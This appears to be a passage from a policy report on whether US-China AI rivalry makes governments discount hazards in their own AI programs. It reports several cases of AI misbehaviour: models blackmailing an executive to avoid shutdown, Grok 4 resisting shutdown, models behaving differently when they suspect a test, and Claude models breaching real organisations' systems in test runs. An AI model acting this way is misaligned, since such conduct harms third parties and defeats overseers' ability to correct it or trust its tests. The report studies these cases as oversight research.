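After the ranking, the memo orders the Pentagon's AI office to measure how quickly its main projects deploy systems and to report the results monthly to the deputy secretary. The office must also measure how much people use the systems and how much the systems help military missions, and future funding will depend mainly on those measures. The memo does not require a count of failures, near misses or skipped tests. If an engineer finds a hidden fault and the project's leader delays a launch by a month to fix it, the next report will show a slower project but will not record the accident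 that the delay may have prevented. A serious failure might eventually reduce the figure for mission impact, but only after it had happened.

Hegseth also wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. He lists "test and evaluation" among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and tells them to approach trade-offs between risks "as if we were at war". A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. This waiver power closely resembles what securitization theory calls an extraordinary measure.

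The board can't waive laws, however, including those on testing. According to CNAS, the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to develop standard ways to assess AI models and to set up a senior committee on policy for advanced AI. The act also requires the intelligence agencies to set standards for testing models before buying them.

Another order requires that, within 180 days, the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". The clause would remove suppliers' limits on lawful uses, whether they set them for political reasons or because they doubt that their models are reliable enough. CNAS says that a dispute between the department and Anthropic in early 2026 came partly from different views about how to deal with unreliable or misaligned models in military work.

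The memo comes closest to discounting the risk, because Hegseth ranks misalignment below another danger without showing any analysis. However, the memo has a classified annex, and the department may have studied the question there or elsewhere.

### The case for the memo's judgment

Hegseth may still be right. Nobody knows how to train a perfectly aligned model, so a department that waited for one would never use AI. Much of the work he has in mind is also fairly safe. The department wants to give commercial models to its three million military and civilian staff, many of whom would use them for office work that a person can check.

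The memo also mostly concerns models that companies have already built. If the Pentagon refused to use them, the companies would still train them, and any danger from training would remain. Replacing models quickly could even remove known faults. CNAS reports that some later models from OpenAI and Anthropic were both more capable and less prone to misbehave than earlier ones. But newer models don't reliably behave better. CNAS also says that xAI's Grok 4, arguably the best model in the world when it came out in July 2025, had a marked tendency to ignore instructions and resist being shut down.

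Delay has risks too. CNAS says the Chinese military is looking for ways to use language models throughout its command and intelligence systems. In 2019, the NSCAI commissioners argued that failing to develop military AI raises as many ethical problems as deploying it, because accurate systems could save soldiers and civilians.

These arguments are much weaker for Agent Network, one of the memo's seven leading projects, which is meant to develop AI agents for managing battles "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Hegseth ranks the risks the same way for this project as for office software, although a misaligned agent managing battles could do a great deal of harm before anyone noticed.

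The memo allows the Barrier Removal Board it created to waive either a two-year certification process for a writing assistant or a three-day test of a targeting agent. The first waiver would be sensible, but the second would look much more like the parliament that always put the neighboring country first. The board's decisions would therefore be better evidence than the memo.

### Security specialists who worry about misalignment

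CNAS calls the Pentagon's urgency appropriate and then spends most of its paper on misalignment, which shows that people who take the Chinese threat seriously can also study hazards at home. It describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave AI models access to the email of a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and that the models were about to be shut down, and leading models regularly tried to blackmail the executive. CNAS accepts that the situation was contrived, and says that models have behaved worse in experiments than in ordinary use.

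Tests can also make a model look safer than it is. In some tests for misalignment, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting it was being tested more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 10% for the previous version. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model linked to this suspicion, the model misbehaved more often. Evaluators with 30 days to approve a new model would struggle to rule out such a problem.

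CNAS thinks misalignment may be more likely in military use. War produces situations that weren't in a model's training, and enemies try to create them. Companies usually train their models to be honest and harmless, but spies sometimes need to deceive people and soldiers sometimes need to use force. A model would have to learn when deception or force is authorized without carrying either over to other situations.

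The paper is only indirect evidence about the government, because CNAS is a private institute. Coefficient Giving, a foundation that has funded much AI safety work, supported the paper. Still, military officials could easily adopt its argument that the advantage will go to whichever country can deploy systems it can rely on. The Action Plan makes a similar case for interpretability research. Misalignment may enter security documents most easily when writers can present it as an obstacle to their country's victory.

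### Government action against American models

In June 2026 the administration restricted access to leading American AI models, a step that a government interested only in beating China would probably have avoided. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes an executive order that called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

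Taking a leading American company's best models off the market for 19 days is strong evidence that rivalry does not always stop a government from restraining its home program. It is weaker evidence of concern about misalignment, because export controls regulate which foreigners can obtain a technology and so suit a government worried about theft or misuse. Officials who feared a loss of control might also have used export controls if they were the quickest legal tool available.

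Early access would let officials test for any of these dangers, including misalignment. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't check what the tests cover. The order and the Pentagon memo are at least compatible. If the government received a model 30 days before release and the military began using it 30 days after, evaluators would have up to 60 days to examine it.

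### Warnings from Beijing and London

Chinese and British officials have been more direct about loss of control. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It also raised the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, and said this could threaten human survival. According to a LessWrong post, *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), the China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

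The party's journal published the warning despite China's rivalry with the United States, which counts against the idea that rivals can't discuss such hazards. But most of the leading models are American, so a Chinese reader could take it as a warning about another country's program. The same month, the Chinese outlet ifeng reported that China's economic planning agency had promised safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. If Guo and Zhang are right about the meaning of *anquan*, those standards may have as much to do with political stability as with misalignment.

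On November 30, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In his remarks, published by the Prime Minister's Office as *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, he clearly raised the risk of losing control, warning that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain has less to lose from restraint than the United States or China, because its leading AI developer, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company. His warning may show only that a government finds this danger easier to discuss when its country isn't one of the two main competitors.

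### President Trump on slowing down

On September 13, 2026, reporters asked President Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or face tighter regulation. He replied that the United States was "leading China in AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way. He compared critics of AI to "very negative forces" who bring up scenarios that will not happen, though he also said he wanted "guardrails" (Trump's answer as reported by Reuters, quoted in Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*).

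Saying that a disaster won't happen, without giving a reason, is the plainest form of discounting. But Trump mentioned guardrails, and may have meant that they will prevent the disasters, in which case he was at least admitting that the hazard exists. A short answer to reporters is also weak evidence of what his advisers have analyzed.

The same day, the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that Congress would not take the lead in regulating AI safety, according to an Axios report that Chen cites. Johnson accepted the need for safety measures to stop AI from running out of control, but he used the language of security only for the loss of America's lead over China, which he called a "national security threat".

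In Chen's article, Xin Qiang of Fudan University in Shanghai makes an argument very close to the one this report is testing. He says that containing China is taking up more attention in American policy, while safety and long-term risks are "in danger of being pushed aside". His view is worth considering, but it appeared in *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in criticizing American policy. The article mentions that Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems in four incidents during tests, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached a critical level of hacking ability. Although it accuses Americans of overlooking their own hazards, it doesn't mention any faults in Chinese models.

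### Rivalry or political outlook

China was a serious competitor both when Biden signed the 2023 order and when Trump's advisers wrote the 2025 plan. Biden's order required companies to report how they trained and tested their most powerful models, whereas Trump's advisers called Biden's actions on AI "dangerous". Rivalry with China can't easily explain this difference if it affected both administrations equally.

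Trump's advisers also opposed regulation for reasons unrelated to foreign competition. The Action Plan quotes Vice President JD Vance, who said that strict rules would unfairly help established companies and paralyze a promising technology. An administration with those beliefs would probably have regulated AI lightly even if China had been ten years behind.

The comparison is imperfect because the rivalry also changed. Chinese models were much closer to American ones by July 2025 than they had been in October 2023, which gave Trump's advisers more reason to worry about losing the lead. Outlook doesn't explain everything either. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that a 2020 order from Trump's first term, on the government's own use of AI, mostly used the language of risk. The January memo and the June restrictions came from the same administration within six months, but they came from different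 departments, and the models had improved in between. A department's job and recent events therefore seem to matter as well.

Political outlook therefore explains the differences among these American documents better than rivalry does, and institutional mandates explain some of the remaining differences. Rivalry still affects how officials act on their outlook. An official who already dislikes regulation can cite China as a reason to refuse it, as Trump did in September, and one who favors caution has to explain why it won't make the country lose its lead. When Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown that month, he said that democratic countries should slow down only as much as they could without losing their lead over China.

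These documents rarely ignore hazards at home, but mostly treat them in little depth. The commissioners, the Action Plan and the Annual Threat Assessment all mentioned such hazards but did not estimate how likely a catastrophe from an American system is, or how much more likely greater speed would make it. Officials were more specific about China's ambitions, and the Pentagon now measures its own speed every month. A change of president while China's position stayed about the same would help show how much of this imbalance comes from the rivalry.

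## Giving an independent body the duty to assess the home program

Many officials who mention hazards in American AI without analyzing them work in offices that have no duty to analyze them. A government could give that duty to people who neither run the program nor gain from its success. Outside assessment may not always be necessary, since scientists racing to build the first atomic bomb examined its worst imaginable danger without any outsider asking them to.

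### The calculation at Los Alamos

In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested to colleagues planning the American bomb that its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion would release more heat, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Arthur Compton, who directed part of the project, as later saying it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run that risk.

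Hans Bethe, another physicist in the group, soon judged the idea extremely unlikely, and the work continued. Emil Konopinski studied it in more detail. In 1946 he, Teller and C. Marvin set out the argument in report LA-602, written at Los Alamos, the secret laboratory that designed the bomb.

A fire spreads only if it gains heat faster than it loses it. The three physicists therefore compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that hot electrons would radiate away:

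Safety factor = energy lost ÷ energy gained

As long as this number stays above 1, the fire goes out. They had no measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they deliberately overestimated the danger. They assumed that nuclei would react whenever they came close enough to touch, that each reaction would release the most energy possible, and that all that energy would stay where it was produced.

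Even so, the safety factor never fell below 1, though it dropped to about 1.6 at a temperature of more than 100 billion degrees. That is a thin margin when an error could mean the end of the world. But no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature. By their estimate, a fission bomb would have had to burn about 1,500 metric tons of material with perfect efficiency, and the first bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. In a larger fire, the electrons would lose extra energy through collisions with light, which would help put the fire out.

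*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* calls this a fairly definitive refutation. It is more skeptical of Compton's claim to an interviewer years later that he would have stopped the project if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. It is hard to see how anyone could have calculated such a figure, because LA-602 contains a ratio of energies, not a probability, and the remaining danger was mostly that the physicists had made a mistake.

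Nobody outside the project could have found an error in the calculation that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. Everyone who checked it worked on the bomb, and the report was classified and was not written until the year after the first test, which took place on July 16, 1945. There was also pressure not to delay. According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), a postponement would have sent President Truman into the Potsdam talks without knowing whether he had a working bomb. Hours before the test, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether it would destroy the world. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, was annoyed at first but later decided that the joke had calmed people's nerves.

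The physicists were right about the atmosphere, but Los Alamos made a serious mistake nine years later. Its designers expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because one form of lithium in the fuel, which they had assumed would hardly react, did react. Fallout sickened people in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Outside reviewers might have missed the same thing, since few people elsewhere knew the physics better.

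The LA-602 case is good evidence that fear of an enemy doesn't always keep people from examining their own program. But conditions were unusually favorable, because the physicists could answer the question using known laws of nature and doing so didn't delay the bomb. Nobody can calculate in the same way whether an AI system has learned the wrong objective. The case also doesn't show what Groves would have done if Konopinski had come to him in July 1945 with a bad result.

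### Taking safety away from the promoters

After World War II, Congress put a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), in charge of nuclear weapons. A 1954 law gave it two more jobs, promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety. In the mid-1960s, specialists updating an accident study for the AEC estimated that the worst reactor accident could kill 45,000 people. The AEC didn't release the update until 1973. The Soviet Union would have gained little from reading it, but the American public might have turned against nuclear power. An agency that promotes a technology can therefore play down its hazards for that reason alone, even without a rival.

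Congress abolished the AEC in 1974 and gave the regulation of civilian reactors to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can license and inspect reactors, order them to shut down and fine their owners. The NRC soon behaved differently from its predecessor in at least one case. In 1975 it published a study, begun under the AEC, that put the chance of a deadly reactor accident very low. An outside panel found in 1978 that the study had badly understated its uncertainty. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, two months before a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted.

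The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island reported that some of the AEC's promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC after the separation. In 2001, NRC staff wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by December 31 so that inspectors could look for cracks. The NRC had the power to close the plant, but the owner objected, and the NRC let it run until February 16, 2002. Workers then discovered that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to limit the owner's losses.

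The 1974 law also left a large gap in oversight by transferring the weapons plants to a new development agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. The people who made material for bombs therefore went on judging the safety of their own work. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, Americans looked more closely at a production reactor at Hanford that, like Chernobyl's, used graphite and had no containment dome. A National Research Council committee reported in 1987 that the department relied almost entirely on its contractors to spot safety problems.

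Congress responded in 1988 by creating the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president appoints its five members, and no more than three can belong to one party. Its staff can enter the weapons plants, read classified records and question employees, and the Board can subpoena evidence. It makes recommendations, which the secretary of energy must publicly accept or reject, but it can't fine anyone or close anything. If the Board finds an imminent or severe danger, it also reports to the president.

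This weaker power has had some effect. When the department stopped making plutonium weapon parts, it left tons of nuclear material in tanks, pipes and containers that were not meant for long-term storage. In 1994 the Board recommended putting the most dangerous material into safe forms within two to three years. The department accepted and did much of the work, but took far longer. It is hard to say how much safer the Board made the plants overall, because the Cold War ended soon after the Board opened and the most hazardous production had largely stopped.

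Congress had given the Board access to secrets, so secrecy was less of an obstacle than one might expect. In May 2018 the department tried to narrow that access with an order that let officials withhold documents about decisions they had not yet made, which are the documents a reviewer most needs. The Board protested, and Congress strengthened its right to information in a law passed in December 2019. The Board's membership has also made it vulnerable. In 2017 its chairman privately proposed abolishing it, and in 2025 it had too few members for a quorum.

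Civilian reactors had an independent regulator 14 years before the weapons plants had even an independent adviser. If this was because Congress trusted a program more when it served national defense, the same could happen with AI. Companies that sell chatbots might face strict outside review long before a military project that builds AI agents to manage battles.

### Writing accidents into the mandate

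A cheaper approach is to have an existing agency assess accidents at home along with other dangers. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in December 2022 as part of a defense bill, is an unusually clear example. It requires the secretary of homeland security and the head of FEMA to assess dangers that could seriously set back human civilization over the next 30 years. These include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, volcanoes, climate change, and intentional or accidental threats from emerging technologies. The last category would cover an American AI system that escaped its operators' control.

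RAND researchers carried out the assessment for the department and published it in October 2024. They included AI as one of six hazards. They could estimate how often large asteroids strike or supervolcanoes erupt from craters and past eruptions, but they had no such record for AI and gave no probability for it. They mostly discussed AI as something that could worsen other dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war. A president could not have used the assessment to decide whether six more weeks of testing were worthwhile. The law requires an update only every ten years, which suits AI much less than volcanoes because AI changes much faster.

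Britain has published a National Risk Register since 2008, based on a classified assessment. Officials describe a reasonable worst case for each danger and score its likelihood and impact on the same scales, whether the cause is a terrorist, a flood or an accident at a British nuclear site. This all-hazards method makes it hard to focus on enemies and overlook accidents, because both appear on one chart. But in the 2023 edition, officials classed AI as a "chronic" risk and left it off the chart. They gave disinformation and reduced economic competitiveness as examples of the harm it might do, in a short passage that did not mention loss of control. They later moved chronic risks into a separate document. If officials had applied the all-hazards method to AI, they would have had to compare a misaligned system with a terrorist attack.

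The European Union comes closest to naming the hazard. Under its AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a code of practice published in July 2025 explains how they can comply. Every signatory must examine four risks, including loss of control, and the code lists misalignment as a possible cause of that loss. Companies have to analyze the risk, say what level they consider acceptable, and report to the European Commission's AI Office before they release a model. They must usually bring in outside evaluators too, though they can skip this if they can't find qualified ones.

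Most leading American developers signed the code, but Meta refused. The Commission gained the power to fine companies in August 2026. Companies send their reports to the AI Office and have to publish only summaries, so outsiders can't easily tell how good the analysis is. The AI Act also exempts systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes. A race with a rival would probably put the most pressure on safety in those systems.

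Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* notes the AI provisions of the American defense act for 2026, which do cover the military. The act created a senior committee, the AI Futures Steering Committee, which must study where advanced AI is heading, what adversaries are doing with it, and how the Pentagon can adopt it while managing the risks. Congress asked for a report by the end of January 2027, and the committee will expire at the end of that year.

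The committee has the right subject but is not independent. One of its two chairs is the deputy secretary, who also receives the Pentagon's monthly figures on how quickly its AI projects are deploying. This could help, because a warning would go straight to someone who can act on it. But it puts promotion and safety in the same office, as the AEC did. If the January report contains a detailed estimate of Chinese progress and only a paragraph on American failures, the mandate will have made little difference.

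These laws make it harder to omit a risk, but an agency can comply with most of them while still giving the risk little weight. A legislature could require more, such as an estimate of how the danger changes with speed, or at least a written explanation of why nobody can make one.

### Evaluators inside the companies

A reviewer who arrives when a model is finished has little time and sees only what the company shows. In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed instead that every leading developer give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would watch how engineers train models and how the finished models behave, check that the company keeps its safety promises, and report incidents. He committed Anthropic to giving this access without waiting for other developers, and the company has since begun working with such evaluators.

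On September 29, six AI companies signed a White House accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight and reports that the administration was considering whether to make them binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House has since given the companies until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, so the agreement has already led to more than self-policing, although a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can still choose a lenient one.

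In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued in November that Congress should turn these practices into law. He proposed five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and government control over the pace of the most advanced work. Under one such limit, developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. He opposes a general pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, but his proposed rules mainly address dangers in the home program.

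By early December, Congress had three bills to consider. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ on who does the testing and how far the government can go:

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
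|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organizations | Independent organizations |
| Control over release | Models must meet federal standards, and the commerce secretary can block them | Developers need approval before release | The government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
| Control over the pace of development | The regulator can limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight | No direct limits | No direct limits |

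FRONTIER began in July with Republican and Democratic sponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original version, which called for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk under uniform national standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is now the only one of the three with a Republican backer.

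SAFE would do the most to address misalignment, because it requires tests before a company uses a model internally as well as before release. An AI agent that writes code inside a laboratory can do damage there long before any customer sees it. The bill's weakness is that, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, most of the other measures would start 18 months after it became law. If it became law in January 2027, they would start in July 2028.

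All three bills would put the regulator in a department whose job includes promoting American business. A safety regulator there might face some of the pressure that the AEC's staff faced, especially if its decisions held up products that the rest of the department was trying to sell abroad. The bills are also aimed at companies, but a model could pass every test and still be dangerous once the Pentagon has built it into a targeting system.

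### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The nonprofit METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, has already done some of this work. In early 2026 it ran a pilot study of AI agents that companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR's later reviews of a single company's report show more clearly what outsiders can achieve.

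In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argues at length that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It gives three main reasons: the models probably lack the ability to do serious harm in secret, they are probably not severely misaligned, and Anthropic's safeguards would probably catch or limit the damage if they were. Anthropic rated the risk as low, up from "very low" in its previous rating, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company analyzed the hazard at length and chose to go ahead, which is much closer to accepting a risk than to omitting or discounting it.

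In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mostly for the first reason, the models' limited abilities. They had much less confidence in the other two reasons. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk.

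The word "low" alone does not show how much this matters. Safety that comes from good training or monitoring might carry over to the next model, but any that depends on limited ability disappears as the models improve, and Anthropic is working hard to improve them.

The reviewers also read material that the public can't. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the published version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which outsiders without access could not have learned.

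But Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, without inspecting the models or the training records, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". If Anthropic's staff had overlooked something, the reviewers would probably have overlooked it too. Anthropic could also have vetoed or censored the review. It made no redactions, and METR says its conclusions didn't change, but a company with something worse to hide might have used its veto.

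METR had more access in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerns the danger that AI will speed up AI research too much. The reviewers saw a private version of the report and much other unpublished data. They agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This disagreement is more specific than those in October, perhaps because of the extra access, though the two reviews addressed different questions.

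Preparing for a review can itself expose mistakes. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed one set of records. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering material for METR's review, though they might have found it eventually anyway. The missing records contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

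Access can't solve the problem of models behaving well because they recognize a test, a problem Anthropic lists among its report's limitations. An evaluator who works beside the engineers every day could rule out many ordinary failures and still not know what a model would do when it believed nobody was checking. The evaluator could tell the government that the risk is uncertain, which would at least keep officials from treating a reassuring test result as proof.

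Government evaluators can also create hazards. The UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and deliberately left it connected to the internet, which was then its normal practice. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended limits in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. The institute published an account of the incident and no longer leaves internet access on by default. Its openness is encouraging, but a body with the duty to assess dangerous systems evidently needs outside checks on its own testing.

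### Delay, leaks and capture

The most obvious objection is that a country in a race doesn't have time for outside review. If China didn't wait as well, a wait of 60 to 90 days would use up most or all of the three-month lead that the best public American models had in December.

Assessment need not add much delay, because it can happen while the program continues. The Los Alamos physicists studied whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere while others built the bomb, and embedded evaluators could examine an AI model during training. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can't delay anything by itself. Delay comes from the power to stop a program, and legislators can decide separately how much of that power to give an assessor.

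Effective safety work can also make a faster pace reasonable. In the earlier speed example, the tests that limited the program to a speed of 0.95 would let the country go almost twice as fast as the best pace without them, and would still cut the total risk from 27.5% to about 20%. This depends on the reviewers finding problems that engineers can fix, since otherwise the review would take time without reducing the risk.

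Leaks are a more reasonable worry for AI than for most technologies, because a thief could copy a whole system. Yet the Board's staff have read classified weapons records since 1989, so a government can at least organize such access. A spy might already recruit any of a company's own staff, and a few evaluators would add little to that danger. An evaluator who worked at all the leading companies would add more, because that person would know how their safeguards differ and where each one's fail, and would be a more valuable target than almost any single employee. Using a separate team for each company would reduce this danger but make comparisons harder.

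Capture is the hardest of the three. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time, and the two are too close socially. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those people. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

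The October review is a partial answer, since a reviewer who only wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have called its report far from adequate. But that criticism didn't stop Anthropic from launching a product. The harder test would come if METR concluded that a nearly finished model was too dangerous to use. Legislation could strengthen METR's position by guaranteeing access and removing the company's veto.

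Amodei's own precedent is the bank supervisor who works alongside a bank's employees. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve's supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it, and the Fed's own review concluded that they had not acted forcefully enough. They had access and had noticed many of the problems, but, as at Davis-Besse, the regulator hesitated to make a company bear the cost of fixing them.

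Companies may also influence the rules before any evaluator starts work. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can produce a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself and notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race. A leader has an interest in rules that slow everyone down equally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, criticizes a leaked Anthropic draft bill because it would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than no bill. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that people outside the company responded coolly to Amodei's proposals. These are good reasons for legislators to write the bill themselves.

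A government-run body would depend less on the companies but more on politicians who want to win the race. With only about five leading developers to watch, it could be fairly small and might be quicker to set up than a new industry of private auditors. It would still need protection from the president who appoints its leaders. Independence doesn't guarantee good judgment. In 1976, the outside experts of Team B exaggerated Soviet strength.

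Legislators could require the head of the program to accept or reject each recommendation in public. The same rule has given the Board most of its influence. Under it, an official who wrote that the risks of going too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment would have to answer a named reviewer's specific finding in a signed reply.

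## Organized dissent, expiry dates and talks with the rival

A government can look for hazards in its own program without setting up a new regulator. It can ask some of its own people to argue against the official view, make emergency permissions expire, or talk to the rival it is racing. Governments have used all three for decades, though rarely to find hazards in their own programs.

### Assigned and sincere dissenters

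A common remedy for groupthink is a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against whatever the group favors. Suppose the prime minister asks a deputy to make the case against skipping the laboratory's safety review. The deputy argues well, but everyone in the room knows the deputy supports the plan, and the cabinet approves it.

In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), the psychologists Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers tested whether such role-playing works as well as real disagreement. Some groups heard from a person who sincerely held a minority view. Others heard from a devil's advocate, and were either told that this person agreed with the assigned position, told that they disagreed with it, or told nothing about their opinion. The groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than any other groups. In a companion experiment the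 same year, Nemeth and other colleagues found that a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for the position they already held.

This may be because a sincere dissenter is taking a risk, so the group can't treat the objection as a performance. After hearing the deputy's speech, a cabinet may also feel that it has dealt with the objections.

Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey (2002) found a similar difference among 201 employees and managers working in groups of three. Groups tend to ask for information that supports the option they already prefer. Real disagreement among members reduced this tendency more than a devil's advocate did.

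Assigned dissent still seems better than none. In a 1986 experiment with management students, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan found that groups with a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that looked for consensus, although the consensus groups were happier with the process.

These experiments leave out much of what makes dissent hard in government, because students don't risk a promotion by disagreeing. An engineer with doubts about the laboratory might keep quiet, but a formal assignment to criticize it would offer some protection. The best devil's advocate may therefore be someone who already has doubts, and a minister could find that person by asking staff privately before the meeting.

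### Israel's review unit

On October 6, 1973, Egypt and Syria surprised Israel with a joint attack. Israeli military intelligence had watched both armies gather, but its senior analysts believed that Egypt would not fight until it had aircraft or missiles able to strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. A commission of inquiry blamed their attachment to this theory for the surprise. Military intelligence then created a small review department to challenge its own conclusions. Israelis often call it *Ipcha Mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite is likely".

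Yosef Kuperwasser, who once ran the service's research division, described the unit in a 2007 paper for the Brookings Institution. Its officers are experienced, and the other analysts respect them. They write papers that oppose the service's estimates and send them directly to the head of military intelligence and the country's main decision-makers. They also write about sudden, unexpected changes for the worse.

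This is a much stronger arrangement than a devil's advocate in a single meeting, because the officers have time, access to secrets and a way to bypass their colleagues. But they still dissent on assignment. If they oppose every estimate, a busy minister has to read each argument to learn whether the objection is serious.

The unit did not prevent the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, which killed about 1,200 people. Israeli press reports say that its head had written warnings in the preceding weeks questioning the prevailing view that Hamas was deterred. If those reports are right, the head did the job of dissenting, but superiors did not act on the warnings. That is a serious failure, but it doesn't show how useful the unit has been overall, since outsiders rarely hear about the estimates it improved.

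The intelligence unit's officers also examine estimates about enemies. Even if they did this perfectly, they might never discover a fault in an Israeli weapon.

### Team B

In 1976 CIA director George H. W. Bush let panels of outside experts examine the secret evidence behind the official estimates of Soviet forces. The agency's analysts became known as Team A and the outsiders as Team B. One panel studied Soviet air defenses and another the accuracy of Soviet missiles. The best-known panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied what Soviet leaders wanted.

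There were good reasons to invite criticism. After the missile gap proved imaginary, American analysts made the opposite mistake for much of the 1960s by repeatedly predicting fewer new Soviet ICBMs than the Soviets built. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter drew attention to these underestimates in 1974.

But the panel was asked only whether the official estimates understated the Soviet threat, not whether they overstated it. In the report, its members described their task as finding out whether a good case could be made that Soviet aims were more ambitious, and so more threatening, than the estimates implied. Pipes and most of his colleagues already distrusted détente, so their dissent was sincere, the kind supported by Nemeth's experiments, but they all disagreed with the estimates in the same direction.

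They then made large errors. They expected the Soviets to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice the number built. Although they found no evidence of a Soviet system that could detect American submarines without using sound, they suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one. Demanding so little proof of an alarming claim is one of Kaufmann's signs of threat inflation.

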